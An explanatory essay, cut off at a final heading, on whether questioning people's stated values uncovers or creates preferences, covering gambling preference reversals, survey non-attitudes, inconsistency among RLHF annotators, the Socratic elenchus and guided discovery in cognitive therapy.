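# Does Challenging People's Stated Values Reveal Their Real Preferences or Manufacture New Ones?

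## What it could mean for a preference to be real

People who ask others about their values, whether for a survey, a clinic or the training of an AI system, usually begin with stated values, meaning what a person says they want or consider important when first asked. Some then challenge the answer with a question, contradiction, counterargument or discussion. Answers often change when challenged, and psychologists, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about what the change means. Anyone who records the second answer in place of the first assumes that it reflects the person's own values.

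Suppose a researcher asks a woman how an AI assistant should behave, and she says it should always tell the whole truth. The researcher then asks whether the assistant should tell a frightened, dying patient everything it knows about the disease when the patient asks what the coming weeks will be like. She revises her answer to say that the assistant should never lie but may leave out what the patient has not asked to hear.

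A transcript of the conversation would read the same under any of three explanations. She may have believed this all along and summed up her view too hastily as "always the whole truth." The question may have produced her answer, in which case a story about a patient whom a kindly doctor deceived would have pushed her just as easily the other way. Or she may have had no view about such cases, formed one on the spot, and now holds it as her own.

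Developers of AI systems collect many judgements like hers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's judgements of its answers. Paid annotators typically compare two answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the AI so that its answers score higher with the reward model. If a system argued with annotators before recording their judgements, the reward model would learn from second answers like the woman's, and it would matter a good deal where those answers came from.

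### Preferences that exist before anyone asks

The economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, from *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), is one version of the view that she believed it all along. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, summarises the hypothesis as saying that each person has coherent preferences, but biases affect their behaviour when a task is unfamiliar. With enough incentive and experience, they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect those stable preferences. The woman's first answer would then be a beginner's error, and the question about the patient would have given her some practice.

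Some philosophers hold a related view about what is good for a person. Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton imagined an ordinary person, A, and an improved version, A+, who has full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. A+ says "what he would want his nonidealized self A to want," rather than what A+ himself wants (quoted in Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*). *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) restates Railton's account as the view that whatever A+ would want A to desire is good for A.

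Railton's view differs from Plott's, which requires the preference to exist in some form before the person finds it. Railton requires only a fact about what the person would want under better conditions, and nothing in the woman's head at the time of the first question has to correspond to that fact.

The main objection, which the philosopher David Sobel pressed in the 1990s, is that no single fully informed standpoint may exist. To compare two lives fairly, A+ must know what each is like from the inside. But not knowing the alternatives is part of what a sheltered life is like, and A+ knows them all. If A+ instead samples the lives one at a time, forgetting each before the next, the verdict may depend on the order or on how the memories return at the end. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Against utilitarianism*, replies that some lives may simply be incomparable. It adds that we could study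 what moves informed people's desires (fun, intimacy, knowledge, autonomy) and judge lives by those causes directly, without imagining an adviser. This may answer the objection for a theory of the good, but it is less help to the researcher, who has to choose which patient to tell the woman about first.

### Two bets and two answers

The original evidence for the opposite view, that people construct preferences when asked for them, comes from gambling experiments. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) used pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the "P bet" offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The "$ bet" offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94.

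In the main experiment, 173 male undergraduates saw such pairs and picked the bet they would rather play from each. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A person who prefers the P bet ought to ask more for it. Yet 127 of the 173 (73%) later put the higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had picked the P bet.

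Students chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher in 42.5% of responses, and made the opposite mismatch in 3.1%. Careless mistakes should have produced both mismatches about equally often, because students picked each kind of bet about half the time. Indifference does not explain the reversals either, since students reported preferences just as strong in the pairs where they reversed as in the pairs where they didn't.

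People's preferences between bets seem to reverse because pricing a bet and choosing between two bets call for different mental work. When people name a price, they start from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjust downward for the odds, usually by too little. When they choose, they can compare the bets feature by feature, which gives the chance of winning more weight. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews later work that fits this account. In one study, overpricing of the long shot produced nearly two-thirds of the reversals, and when experimenters replaced cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversal fell from 41% to 24%.

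Choosing between gambles for a few dollars is very different from deciding whether to be honest at a deathbed, but Slovic also describes a choice that involves lives. Asked to choose between two road safety programmes, 67% of people took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by those numbers, only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

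Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences while answering, rather than just reporting them. He borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third umpire's view.

That is a little too strong, at least as an interpretation of the bets. Presumably every student in the experiment wanted better odds and more money before anyone asked, but they seem to have had no fixed idea of how much of one to give up for the other. The woman may likewise care about honesty and about sparing people fear without ever having settled how to trade one off against the other.

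The psychologist Nick Chater goes much further in *The Mind is Flat* (2018). *Out with folk psychology, in with what?* (Blackmore and Troscianko, 2018) describes his view that we have no mental depths to explore, and that the inner world we seem to consult is a story we invent from moment to moment. For Chater, there is therefore no point asking which wording of a question reveals what people really want. Beckett, in *The Mind is Flat by Nick Chater*, objects that controlled experiments give tiny glimpses of the mind and cannot support such a broad conclusion. The objection seems right. When answers vary with the wording of a question, we can conclude that the wording contributes something, but not how much the person contributes.

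Chater thinks improvisation has limits. The improvising mind, Chater writes, works to stay "in character", like a judge who decides each new case by consulting and reinterpreting earlier ones. Blackmore and Troscianko object that this brings back the mental depths Chater rejects, since earlier thoughts now shape later ones. The concession is useful to anyone trying to gather values, because a newly formed preference could still be the only one that fits a person's past, just as precedents may leave room for only one ruling in a new case.

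### Would people correct the reversals?

Defenders of pre-existing preferences can reply that a reversal may simply be a mistake, which people would correct once they noticed it. Lichtenstein and Slovic looked into this by having 14 students play for real money. The students made each choice and gave each price three times, and were reminded of their earlier answers before the last round. Six reversed at every opportunity and five sometimes did. The researchers then interviewed these eleven and tried to talk them out of their reversals.

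Lichtenstein and Slovic's strongest argument was a money pump, a series of trades in which a person with inconsistent preferences keeps losing money. They released part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safer bet all three times but in the last round priced the long shot at 550 points and the safer bet at 400. He should be willing to buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and sell that back for 400. He would then be down 150 points and own neither bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

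Six of the eleven students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings. The nine changes may not all have been corrections, because the interviewers argued only for changing the answers, grew more directive when a student resisted, and were ready to call the pattern irrational. Some of the nine students may have seen a mistake, while others may have shown a demand effect, changing their answers to suit what the questioner seemed to want.

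Experiments without an interviewer have given mixed results. In 1979, Plott and a fellow economist, David Grether, set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals. They listed thirteen possible flaws, designed their study to account for them, and got the reversals anyway. Slovic reports that other economists did eventually make reversals disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This is the best evidence for Plott's hypothesis, but it is weaker than it looks, because a player can escape the penalty by changing either the price or the choice, and the result need not be what the player wanted at the start. Sugden and his colleagues tested the hypothesis on other departures from the standard theory of rational choice, of which the Allais problem is the most famous, and found that these departures often survived repeated, paid experience.

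The psychologist Daniel Kahneman changed his position on this question. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, he and Amos Tversky wrote that people normally correct such anomalies when they notice them but, as Sugden points out, gave no evidence for this. In emails to Sugden in 2015, Kahneman made the narrower claim that people can resolve some of their conflicting answers but not others.

Kahneman's example of a conflict that people resolve is a trip to the theatre. People said whether they would buy another ticket if they arrived and found they had lost theirs, and whether they would still buy one if they had instead lost the same amount in cash. Those who heard the lost-ticket question first often said no, then switched to yes after the cash question. Those who heard the cash question first said yes to both, so the two groups tended to reach the same answer.

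The contrasting example is a choice between programmes to fight a disease. Many people change their choice depending on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost. When Kahneman and Tversky showed people their two conflicting answers, they were "dumbfounded", and neither answer felt more like their own. Kahneman described both observations as informal and gave no figures, so they prove little. But they do show how a conflict that a person's commitments settle would differ from one that those commitments leave open.

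### Putting a value into words

The philosopher Charles Taylor thought that we partly find and partly make our most important values. His *Responsibility for Self* (1976) discusses what he calls strong evaluation, in which people judge whether their desires are worthy and don't just weigh which is stronger. In an example from Meijer's *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (2018), picking vanilla ice cream over strawberry involves no judgement of worth, but leaving the ice cream to save a drowning child does. The woman's revision also involves a judgement of worth, which is one reason to be cautious about applying results about bets to it.

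Taylor argues that when people try to say what they hold important, they are giving shape to something inchoate rather than describing a fixed object, as they do when they call a table brown. Taylor's example is a man fighting obesity who sees the struggle as a matter of dignity until someone persuades him to see it as a matter of getting more satisfaction overall. His goal is still to stop eating cream cake, but the desire behind it is now a different one. Taylor also holds that some formulations are more truthful than others and some are self-deluding, because each has to be faithful to a "largely inarticulated sense of what is of decisive importance."

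Taylor argues that something exists before we put it into words, using Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between staying with his ailing mother and joining the Resistance. If the young man's own choice had created the two claims on him, he could end the dilemma by declaring one of them void. He cannot, so the claims must come from somewhere else. This seems a good argument that the claims exist before he chooses, but it does not show that he already has a ranking of them. Taylor allows that they may seem quite incommensurable to the young man.

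A further question is what makes a newly formed view the person's own. Harry Frankfurt suggested that a desire is truly mine if I also want to be moved by it. Watson objects that this second want is just another desire, with no special authority over the rest. He looks instead to a person's values, which they use to judge what is worth doing. People can disown some of their values, but only by judging them against others they keep. By that test, the woman's revised view is hers if she now judges other cases by it, but not if she merely said it.

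### Constructed and manufactured preferences

A preference can be constructed, meaning that a person forms it when asked, and still be real. The person may or may not go on to endorse it. Calling a preference constructed describes only how it came about. The following terms distinguish that from whether the questioner is responsible for its content.

A challenge reveals an answer if the person's existing commitments already settle it, so that fair challenges from different directions lead to the same answer. (Economists use "revealed preference" to mean a preference inferred from choices.) A challenge manufactures a preference if the answer comes from the direction or pressure of the challenge, and an equally good challenge in the other direction would have reversed it. A challenge can reveal an answer in this sense even if the person had to construct it, just as a judge may have to work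 out a ruling that the precedents had already settled.

Suppose the researcher had begun with the patient whom the kindly doctor deceived. If the woman still ends up with "never lie, but you need not say everything", her answer probably came from commitments she already had, even if she had never put it into words before. If she instead ends up demanding full disclosure in every case, each story manufactured its own answer. She might also hear both stories, find that nothing she already believes decides between them, and settle on a rule that she goes on to use. That rule is hers, even though she constructed it and no challenge revealed it.

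Someone's willingness to stand by a new answer is only limited evidence that it reflects a real preference. People sometimes defend an answer that an experimenter has secretly swapped for their own, an effect known as choice blindness. Sugden similarly doubts Kahneman's appeal to the answers that people feel express their true selves, because that feeling may also vary with the context in which someone asks about it. First answers can be unreliable too, since some are non-attitudes, given by people with no opinion on the matter.

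The definitions depend on what counts as "fair" and "equally good". A moving story about a frightened patient and a dry paragraph about informed consent are not equally good challenges, so if the woman gives way only to the story, the difference may come from the writing.

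## Measuring answers before challenging them

Some people who change their answer after a challenge would have changed it anyway. If the researcher had asked the woman about honesty again two weeks later, without mentioning a dying patient, she might still have answered differently. A plain re-ask, which repeats a question with no challenge, measures how many answers change anyway. Researchers who skip it risk attributing those changes to the challenge.

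### Fixed opinions and coin tosses

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in several interviews over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, while 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. From voting records, Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

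A person's first answer predicted their third as accurately as their second answer did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answer should have predicted the third better. Converse concluded that some people hold a fixed opinion on a given issue, while the rest have "non-attitudes" and answer at random.

To test this, Converse picked the question of whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, on which he expected few real changes of mind. If he was right, everyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was answering at random, so their second and third answers should have a correlation of zero. Those who had not switched would be a mixture of people with fixed opinions and people who had repeated their answer by chance, and he predicted a correlation of .47 for them. The actual correlations were .004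 and .49. Other questions fitted less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who really had changed their minds.

Converse checked whether badly written questions could explain the unstable answers. He looked at people who had shown a particular interest in an issue when talking freely in their interviews. Their answers to the standard questions on that issue were much steadier, so the wording seems to have worked well enough for people who cared.

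### People with too many opinions

Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) looks at a later survey in which only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer after six months, when about 30% would have done so by chance. They think most people whose answers change have several opinions rather than none. People hold a mix of considerations, many of them conflicting, and answer from whichever come to mind.

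One teacher in their study wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. If a challenger had brought up schools in the second interview, the teacher might well have switched back, and the challenger would have seemed persuasive.

Zaller and Feldman asked some people, in both interviews, what they had been thinking as they answered. On whether the government should guarantee jobs, 91% of those whose remarks all supported the same side gave the same answer twice, compared with half of those whose remarks were evenly split, though there were only seven people in that group. Remarks from a single interview hardly predicted who would switch. The teacher did not sound torn in either interview, so asking people once whether they have mixed feelings will miss much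 of the conflict.

Other political scientists, including Christopher Achen, argued that people have stable attitudes but that surveys measure them with error, because it is hard to fit an attitude to a vaguely worded question. Zaller and Feldman reply that this "error" often makes up half or more of the variation in answers, and that calling it error does not explain it. Their objection is fair, but one test did not support their own theory, which implies that people who stop to think should recall more considerations and so give steadier answers. When the researchers had people do this, their answers were no steadier, and those of less politically aware people were less steady. The comparison was imperfect, because the people told to stop and think had no explicit way to decline the question.

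### The arithmetic of asking twice

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A share *s* of people have a fixed answer, and the rest toss a coin each time. Everyone in the first group repeats their answer and half of the others do so by luck, so the share of people who agree with themselves is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

If 80% of people give the same answer twice, then *s*, the share with a fixed opinion, is 60%. The other 40% choose between the two answers at random, so half of them, or 20% of the whole sample, switch. If 20% of people switch after a challenge, the challenge may therefore have had no effect. It would still look successful if the challenger argued against each person's first answer, because every random switch would be to the challenger's side. By the same arithmetic, Converse's 13 in 20 would mean that only 30% of people had a fixed opinion on a typical question.

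The same figures could come from people like the teacher. Suppose each person has a usual answer that they give about 89% of the time, rather than a fixed answer or a coin toss. Asked twice, they would give the same answer both times, usual or unusual, about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). Asking a third time would not show which account is right, because under either one about 70% of people would give the same answer all three times.

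Converse's test is therefore weaker evidence for non-attitudes than it looks. People who are torn between the two sides can produce the same result, as long as each person's chance of answering either way stays the same from one interview to the next. Converse saw that people torn exactly evenly would also answer at random, but he thought it absurd that one question could leave so many people in perfect balance. For someone about to challenge people's answers, though, the 20% matters more than the reason for it.

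Moral choices can also change when the same question is repeated. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people made their usual choice about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they departed from it about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult. Answers from any two sessions would differ somewhat more often than that, since either one could be the exception. Even without any argument, then, answers change most in the controversial cases that people are most likely to argue about.

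### Annotators who contradict themselves

AI developers rarely ask the same annotator to judge the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether annotators' judgements are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They sort the judgements into four kinds:

- Non-attitudes carry no information about values, so developers should leave them out or give them less weight.
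- Constructed preferences carry some information, but developers should interpret them cautiously and try to ask better questions.
- Measurement artifacts come from careless reading or confusion about the task, and call for clearer tasks or better screening.
- Genuine preferences reflect an annotator's values or tastes, even if the annotator has not fully settled them. Developers should train on these.

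The line between constructed and genuine preferences is too sharp, because a preference can be both.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks: repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of the options, and compare answers to different items that involve the same value. They take changes over time as a sign of non-attitudes and changes with wording as a sign of constructed preferences. But the teacher changed sides within a month and had real reasons both times, so a change over time doesn't always indicate a non-attitude. The checks also miss annotators who understand the task differently from others but consistently, such as one who always takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive when others take it to mean informative.

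The researchers applied some of these checks to two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers, they found 44 cases in which someone had given the same answer scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

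These classifications depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they predictably classed every inconsistent score for greetings and similar small talk as a non-attitude. They also looked only at inconsistent scores, so we cannot tell from the 25 cases how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent and found that in 16.7% of cases an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But some of the pairs are not quite equivalent. One prompt asks how a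 security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while its partner asks for detailed steps without that condition, so a careful annotator could rate them differently.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

The paper's best-known claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by 13 points. The appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators, who rated prompts as more harmful, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only half as much, or between 6 and 7 points.

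To see how labels would change, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority view, using a score of 50 as the cutoff for "harmful". Drawing only from the consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, although nobody proposes keeping only the inconsistent annotators. Li and colleagues had also deliberately included many borderline prompts, whose labels flip easily, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many labels would change if half the annotators were dropped at random.

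The "inconsistent" annotators had not necessarily contradicted themselves. For this analysis, the researchers compared how much a person's ratings varied across prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm near 100 counts as consistent. Someone who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for instructions may count as inconsistent, and will also give lower ratings on average. This could explain part of the gap between the two halves.

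Even a real contradiction does not prove that a person has no preference. The person may have misread the question, changed their mind, or had good reasons on both sides. People can also repeat an answer without having a preference. In the coin-toss example, 80 of every 100 people repeated their answer, and 20 of those 80 were tossing coins.

Removing people who waver can also bias the sample. Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted inconsistency, so the remaining annotators would probably be demographically similar to the original group. But they would be stricter about harm than that group, and checking only the demographics would not reveal this.

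An alternative is to give less reliable annotators less weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a way to score annotators' reliability without penalising them for being given ambiguous comparisons. But the method scores them against a single estimated "true" preference for each comparison, so someone who steadily holds a minority view would look unreliable. When the aim is to learn people's values, it seems better to keep everyone, record how steady each person's answers are, and check whether excluding the people who waver changes the conclusions.

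### What to record first

Before challenging anyone, a researcher should record the person's answer, how confident they are in it, and how important the issue is to them. Confidence gives some idea of which answers will last. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of the 75 comparisons, but in only 59% (17 of 29) of those where they had first called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but the pattern fits what Boerstler and colleagues found about difficult choices.

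Surveys need a separate question about importance, because people can consider an issue very important and still have mixed feelings about it. Zaller and Feldman describe experiments in which people reported both. These people's answers shifted by 19 percentage points on average, depending on which questions came first.

The researcher should also ask a reworded version of the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same annotators score AI answers one at a time and, separately, choose between them in pairs. The choices matched the scores in only 60% of cases, or 88% if "no preference" counts as a match with anything. This resembles the inconsistency between the prices students put on bets and their choices between those bets. A reworded question must still ask for the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that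 asking whether an answer is "accurate and complete", rather than just accurate, adds a second test.

The plain re-ask should come after a delay. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items before it, preferably holding it in a separate session, and waiting one to two weeks for the most thorough checks. The delay should also match the time between the first answer and the answer after the challenge, since people may waver more over two weeks than over ten minutes. Asking "are you sure?" straight away does not replace this delayed re-ask. When Boerstler and colleagues had people in their second study confirm each choice of patient, people changed their choice less than 2% of the time, even on the controversial pairs.

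Finally, people need an explicit option to say they have no opinion. When Zaller and Feldman's interviewers offered one, 38% of the less politically aware people gave no opinion, compared with 4% when they did not. Some people who take the option may still have a view that they cannot put into words. Zaller later reassessed his work and wrote that he had understated the force of opinions that people may be unable to articulate in a survey. Researchers can therefore still challenge someone who reports no opinion, but they should record any resulting view as a new answer, since the person had stated no value to change.

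## Socratic questioning

Once a researcher has recorded someone's first answer, the oldest way to challenge it is to ask questions until the person sees that it conflicts with other things they believe. Socrates does this in Plato's early dialogues. Scholars call the method the elenchus, from a Greek word that often means refutation. The philosopher Gregory Vlastos set out its steps in "The Socratic Elenchus" (1983), and *Socratic Philosophizing* (Wolfsdorf, 2012) reviews the long dispute that followed. In outline:

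1. A person asserts *p* as their own belief.
2. Socrates gets them to agree to further claims, *q* and *r*, usually without arguing for them.
3. He argues, and the person agrees, that *q* and *r* together imply not-*p*.
4. He concludes that *p* is false, and the person gives it up.

In Socratic questioning, the person answering has to mean what they say. Davidson's *Plato's Philosopher* notes that Socrates often insists on this. When Protagoras offers to grant a point if Socrates wishes, Socrates angrily refuses, because he wants to test what Protagoras himself believes. If someone granted claims only out of politeness, a contradiction between them would reveal nothing about that person's values.

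### What Polus already believed

In Plato's *Gorgias* (in Lamb's 1925 translation), Polus, a follower of the orator Gorgias, says that suffering wrong is worse than doing it. Socrates replies that Polus, like everyone else, already believes the opposite. Polus says that nobody believes it. Socrates then gets him to agree to three claims:

- Doing wrong is "fouler", or more shameful, than suffering it.
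- One thing is fouler than another only if it is more painful, more evil, or both.
- Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it.

It follows that doing wrong is more evil, and so worse. Socrates asks whether anyone would choose the greater evil, and Polus answers, "I think not, by this argument at least." Socrates takes this as proof that he was right about what Polus believed.

The contradiction shows only that the three claims and Polus's original view cannot all be true. Roberts observes in *Callicles' Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato's Gorgias* that Polus could make his beliefs consistent by dropping any one of the four.

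Another character, Callicles, would drop the first claim. He complains that Polus accepted it only because he was ashamed to say what he really thought. In Callicles's view, doing wrong is more shameful only by convention, because the weak made the rules to restrain the strong. By nature, he says, suffering wrong is both worse and more shameful. Someone who holds this view can answer all of Socrates's questions without contradicting himself.

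Roberts sees little evidence that Polus had this distinction in mind, so Callicles may be reading his own opinion into Polus's answers. But the complaint about shame is serious for anyone who gathers values this way, because if Polus agreed only to avoid embarrassment in company, then embarrassment also produced his final answer.

The second claim has a different weakness. Socrates gets Polus to accept it by discussing beautiful things, which he says are either useful or pleasant to look at. But when he turns to wrongdoing, he asks whether it pains the wrongdoer and never mentions the people looking on. Polus could have replied that doing wrong is fouler because it is more painful to watch. Vlastos thought the argument invalid and other scholars have defended it, but Polus accepted it without objecting. People often cannot find the flaw in an argument right away, so their agreement that *q*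 and *r* imply not-*p* may mean only that they could not think of an objection in time.

### Why *p* should be the claim to go

Vlastos called this gap "the problem of the elenchus", and suggested that Socrates filled it with two assumptions:

- (A) Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that imply it is false.
- (B) Socrates's own moral beliefs are consistent.

Suppose Socrates had a false moral belief. By (A), he would also have true beliefs that contradict it, so his beliefs would be inconsistent, which (B) rules out. All his moral beliefs must therefore be true. Since he believes *q* and *r*, the false claim must be *p*. If Polus took back *q* instead, then by (A) Polus would still have other true beliefs that Socrates could use to argue against *p* again.

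Assumption (A) is a very strong version of the idea that challenging people's stated values reveals their real preferences. It implies that everyone already has within them what they need to reach the right answer, and that a patient enough questioner can always bring it out.

Wolfsdorf describes several objections. Socrates's only evidence for (A) is that he has always won such arguments, but Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith point out that in winning he exposed inconsistencies but did not show which of the conflicting beliefs was true. Richard Kraut adds that Socrates has a limited stock of arguments, so he cannot be sure of finding another each time someone takes back a premise. Kraut also doubts (B), because he thinks Socrates is sincere in saying that moral questions perplex him.

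Even if both assumptions were true, they might not show that all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true. Brickhouse and Smith note that the true beliefs in (A) need not be moral ones. Socrates' moral beliefs could therefore be consistent, as (B) requires, and still include a false one that conflicts only with a non-moral fact he accepts.

Vlastos soon conceded to Kraut that Socrates shows no sign of holding (A) outside the *Gorgias*. He said that in the earlier dialogues Socrates just picks premises so reasonable, and so entrenched in the other person's thinking, that he sees little risk of anyone taking them back.

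Kraut thinks there was never a problem to solve, because every argument starts from undefended premises and Socrates can prove something from premises that are compelling in themselves. This seems a reasonable defence of Socrates, who wants to find out how people should live. But it does not help someone who wants to find out what Polus values, because a premise that the questioner finds compelling may be the one Polus holds most loosely.

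Hugh Benson argues that Socrates's questions can show people only that their beliefs conflict, and hence that they lack the knowledge they thought they had. Similarly, a researcher can safely conclude only that the value, as first stated, is inconsistent with the rest of what the person said. People still have to decide what to change, and they can get it wrong. Davidson warns that since some of our beliefs are false and we do not know which, making them consistent may leave us with fewer true ones.

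The practical rule is that the person must be free to drop *q* or *r* instead of *p*. Any three claims that cannot all be true yield three valid arguments, one against each claim:

*q* and *r* imply not-*p*
*p* and *r* imply not-*q*
*p* and *q* imply not-*r*

There is no logical reason to challenge one of the three claims rather than another. The questioner chooses which claim to challenge by asking about it first and treating the other two as settled.

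In the example of the woman and the dying patient, *p* was that an AI assistant should always tell the whole truth. Let *q* be the claim that it should never frighten a dying patient, and *r* the claim that the whole truth would frighten this one. The woman gave up *p*. She could instead have dropped *q*, on the grounds that a patient who asks has accepted the risk of being frightened, or *r*, if she thinks that not knowing is usually more frightening. If the researcher had begun with *q* and then asked about honesty, *q* might have looked like the claim that needed revising.

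A fairer questioner would write down the three claims, explain why they conflict, and ask the woman whether she would change one, and which, or leave the conflict unresolved. The questioner should also ask how sure she is of each claim before she knows what follows from it. If she then drops the one she was least sure of, that is some evidence that her choice came from her own commitments.

### Counterexamples and reasons

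Experiments have tested whether people do give up *p*. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel studied people who strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, that we should do whatever has the best overall result. They gave these people a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority judge it wrong to follow the principle, as in the well-known case of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for the organs. After considering the dilemma, people endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted for several hours.

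This is close to what Socrates did to Polus, except that nobody argued. People's own judgement of the case contradicted the principle. The result fits the idea that the challenge uncovered an existing view, since people seem to have already opposed such killings and stated their principle too broadly. But the researchers had chosen a case on which nearly everyone agrees. Where people are divided, they might keep the principle and change their judgement of the case, which the method of reflective equilibrium explicitly allows. A few hours is also short compared with the weeks over which people's answers are known to waver.

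Matthew Stanley and colleagues found much less change in *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018). People chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then chose again. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Whatever they read, people were more likely to keep their first decision than to change it.

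The group that read only supporting reasons shows roughly how many people would have switched without any opposition. Simply asking people again would have been a better comparison, since supporting reasons may have made them more settled. Still, the small difference between the groups suggests that a written list of reasons rarely creates a new moral decision.

The first decisions may not have expressed deep commitments. People also rated the reasons on their own side more favourably, even when they said they had reached their decision by reasoning. Someone who picked an option almost at random might therefore defend it as firmly as someone with a deep commitment. If a person marks down every objection, the survival of their stated value is weaker evidence of commitment than it seems.

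The two sets of results are compatible. Horne and colleagues measured how strongly people agreed with a general principle, which can fall a little without anyone switching sides, while Stanley and colleagues counted reversals of a decision. The results may also differ because people trust a conflict they notice in their own judgements more than reasons someone else gives them, and psychotherapists have long suspected something similar.

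### Changing minds or guiding discovery

Cognitive therapists, who help clients examine the beliefs behind their distress, use a gentler form of Socratic questioning. In a 1993 talk, the psychologist Christine Padesky objected that many of them taught it as a way to change clients' minds, when it should guide discovery. *Action, Dialogue & Discovery* (Padesky, 2019) returns to her original example, a depressed man called Stuart who says, "I'm a complete failure in every way." One therapist tries to change his mind by reminding him of his successes. Another asks questions that help Stuart work out that he wants to talk to his children more, laugh more and encourage them.

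Padesky divides the method into four stages. The therapist asks for information, listens with empathy, summarises what the client has said, and then asks what the client makes of it. A typical last question is "How do these ideas fit with your original belief?" This leaves the client to decide what, if anything, has to change, whereas Socrates announced the conclusion himself.

The summary is the stage of Socratic questioning most worth using in research on values. Padesky used to teach counsellors to paraphrase, but now recommends repeating the client's exact words, preferably in writing. If a client says "I had a tough week" and the therapist calls it "challenging", the client has to stop and work out whether that is the right word. A researcher who rewords "never lie, but you need not say everything" as "compassionate honesty" creates the same difficulty, and may record a value the participant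 never expressed.

Guided discovery can still lead people to the guide's conclusion. Halder, in *An explanation of Guided Discovery in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*, warns that clients may find it easier to agree than to disagree, and so give the answers they think the therapist wants. Halder illustrates the method with a fictional client who asks the therapist to just tell her about alcohol and sleep. When asked what would happen then, she says she would listen if it were interesting. A few questions later, she says that she would not have believed the therapist and that it is better to work things out herself. Halder presents this as discovery, but the questions all lead toward the therapist's approach, and the client ends up agreeing with it.

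Padesky's later advice also suits therapy better than measurement. She recommends asking clients how they would like to be, and showing support for their aspirations with a genuine smile and keen interest. This may well help Stuart, but in an interview about values, people would learn from the smile which answers were welcome.

There is little evidence that the method works, even as therapy. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023), a research review, concludes that Socratic questioning seems to reduce depression from one session to the next, but finds no studies of whether patients are better off at the end of treatment. Such studies would not show where patients' new beliefs came from, because a belief the therapist planted could also make them feel better.

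### Confronting drinkers

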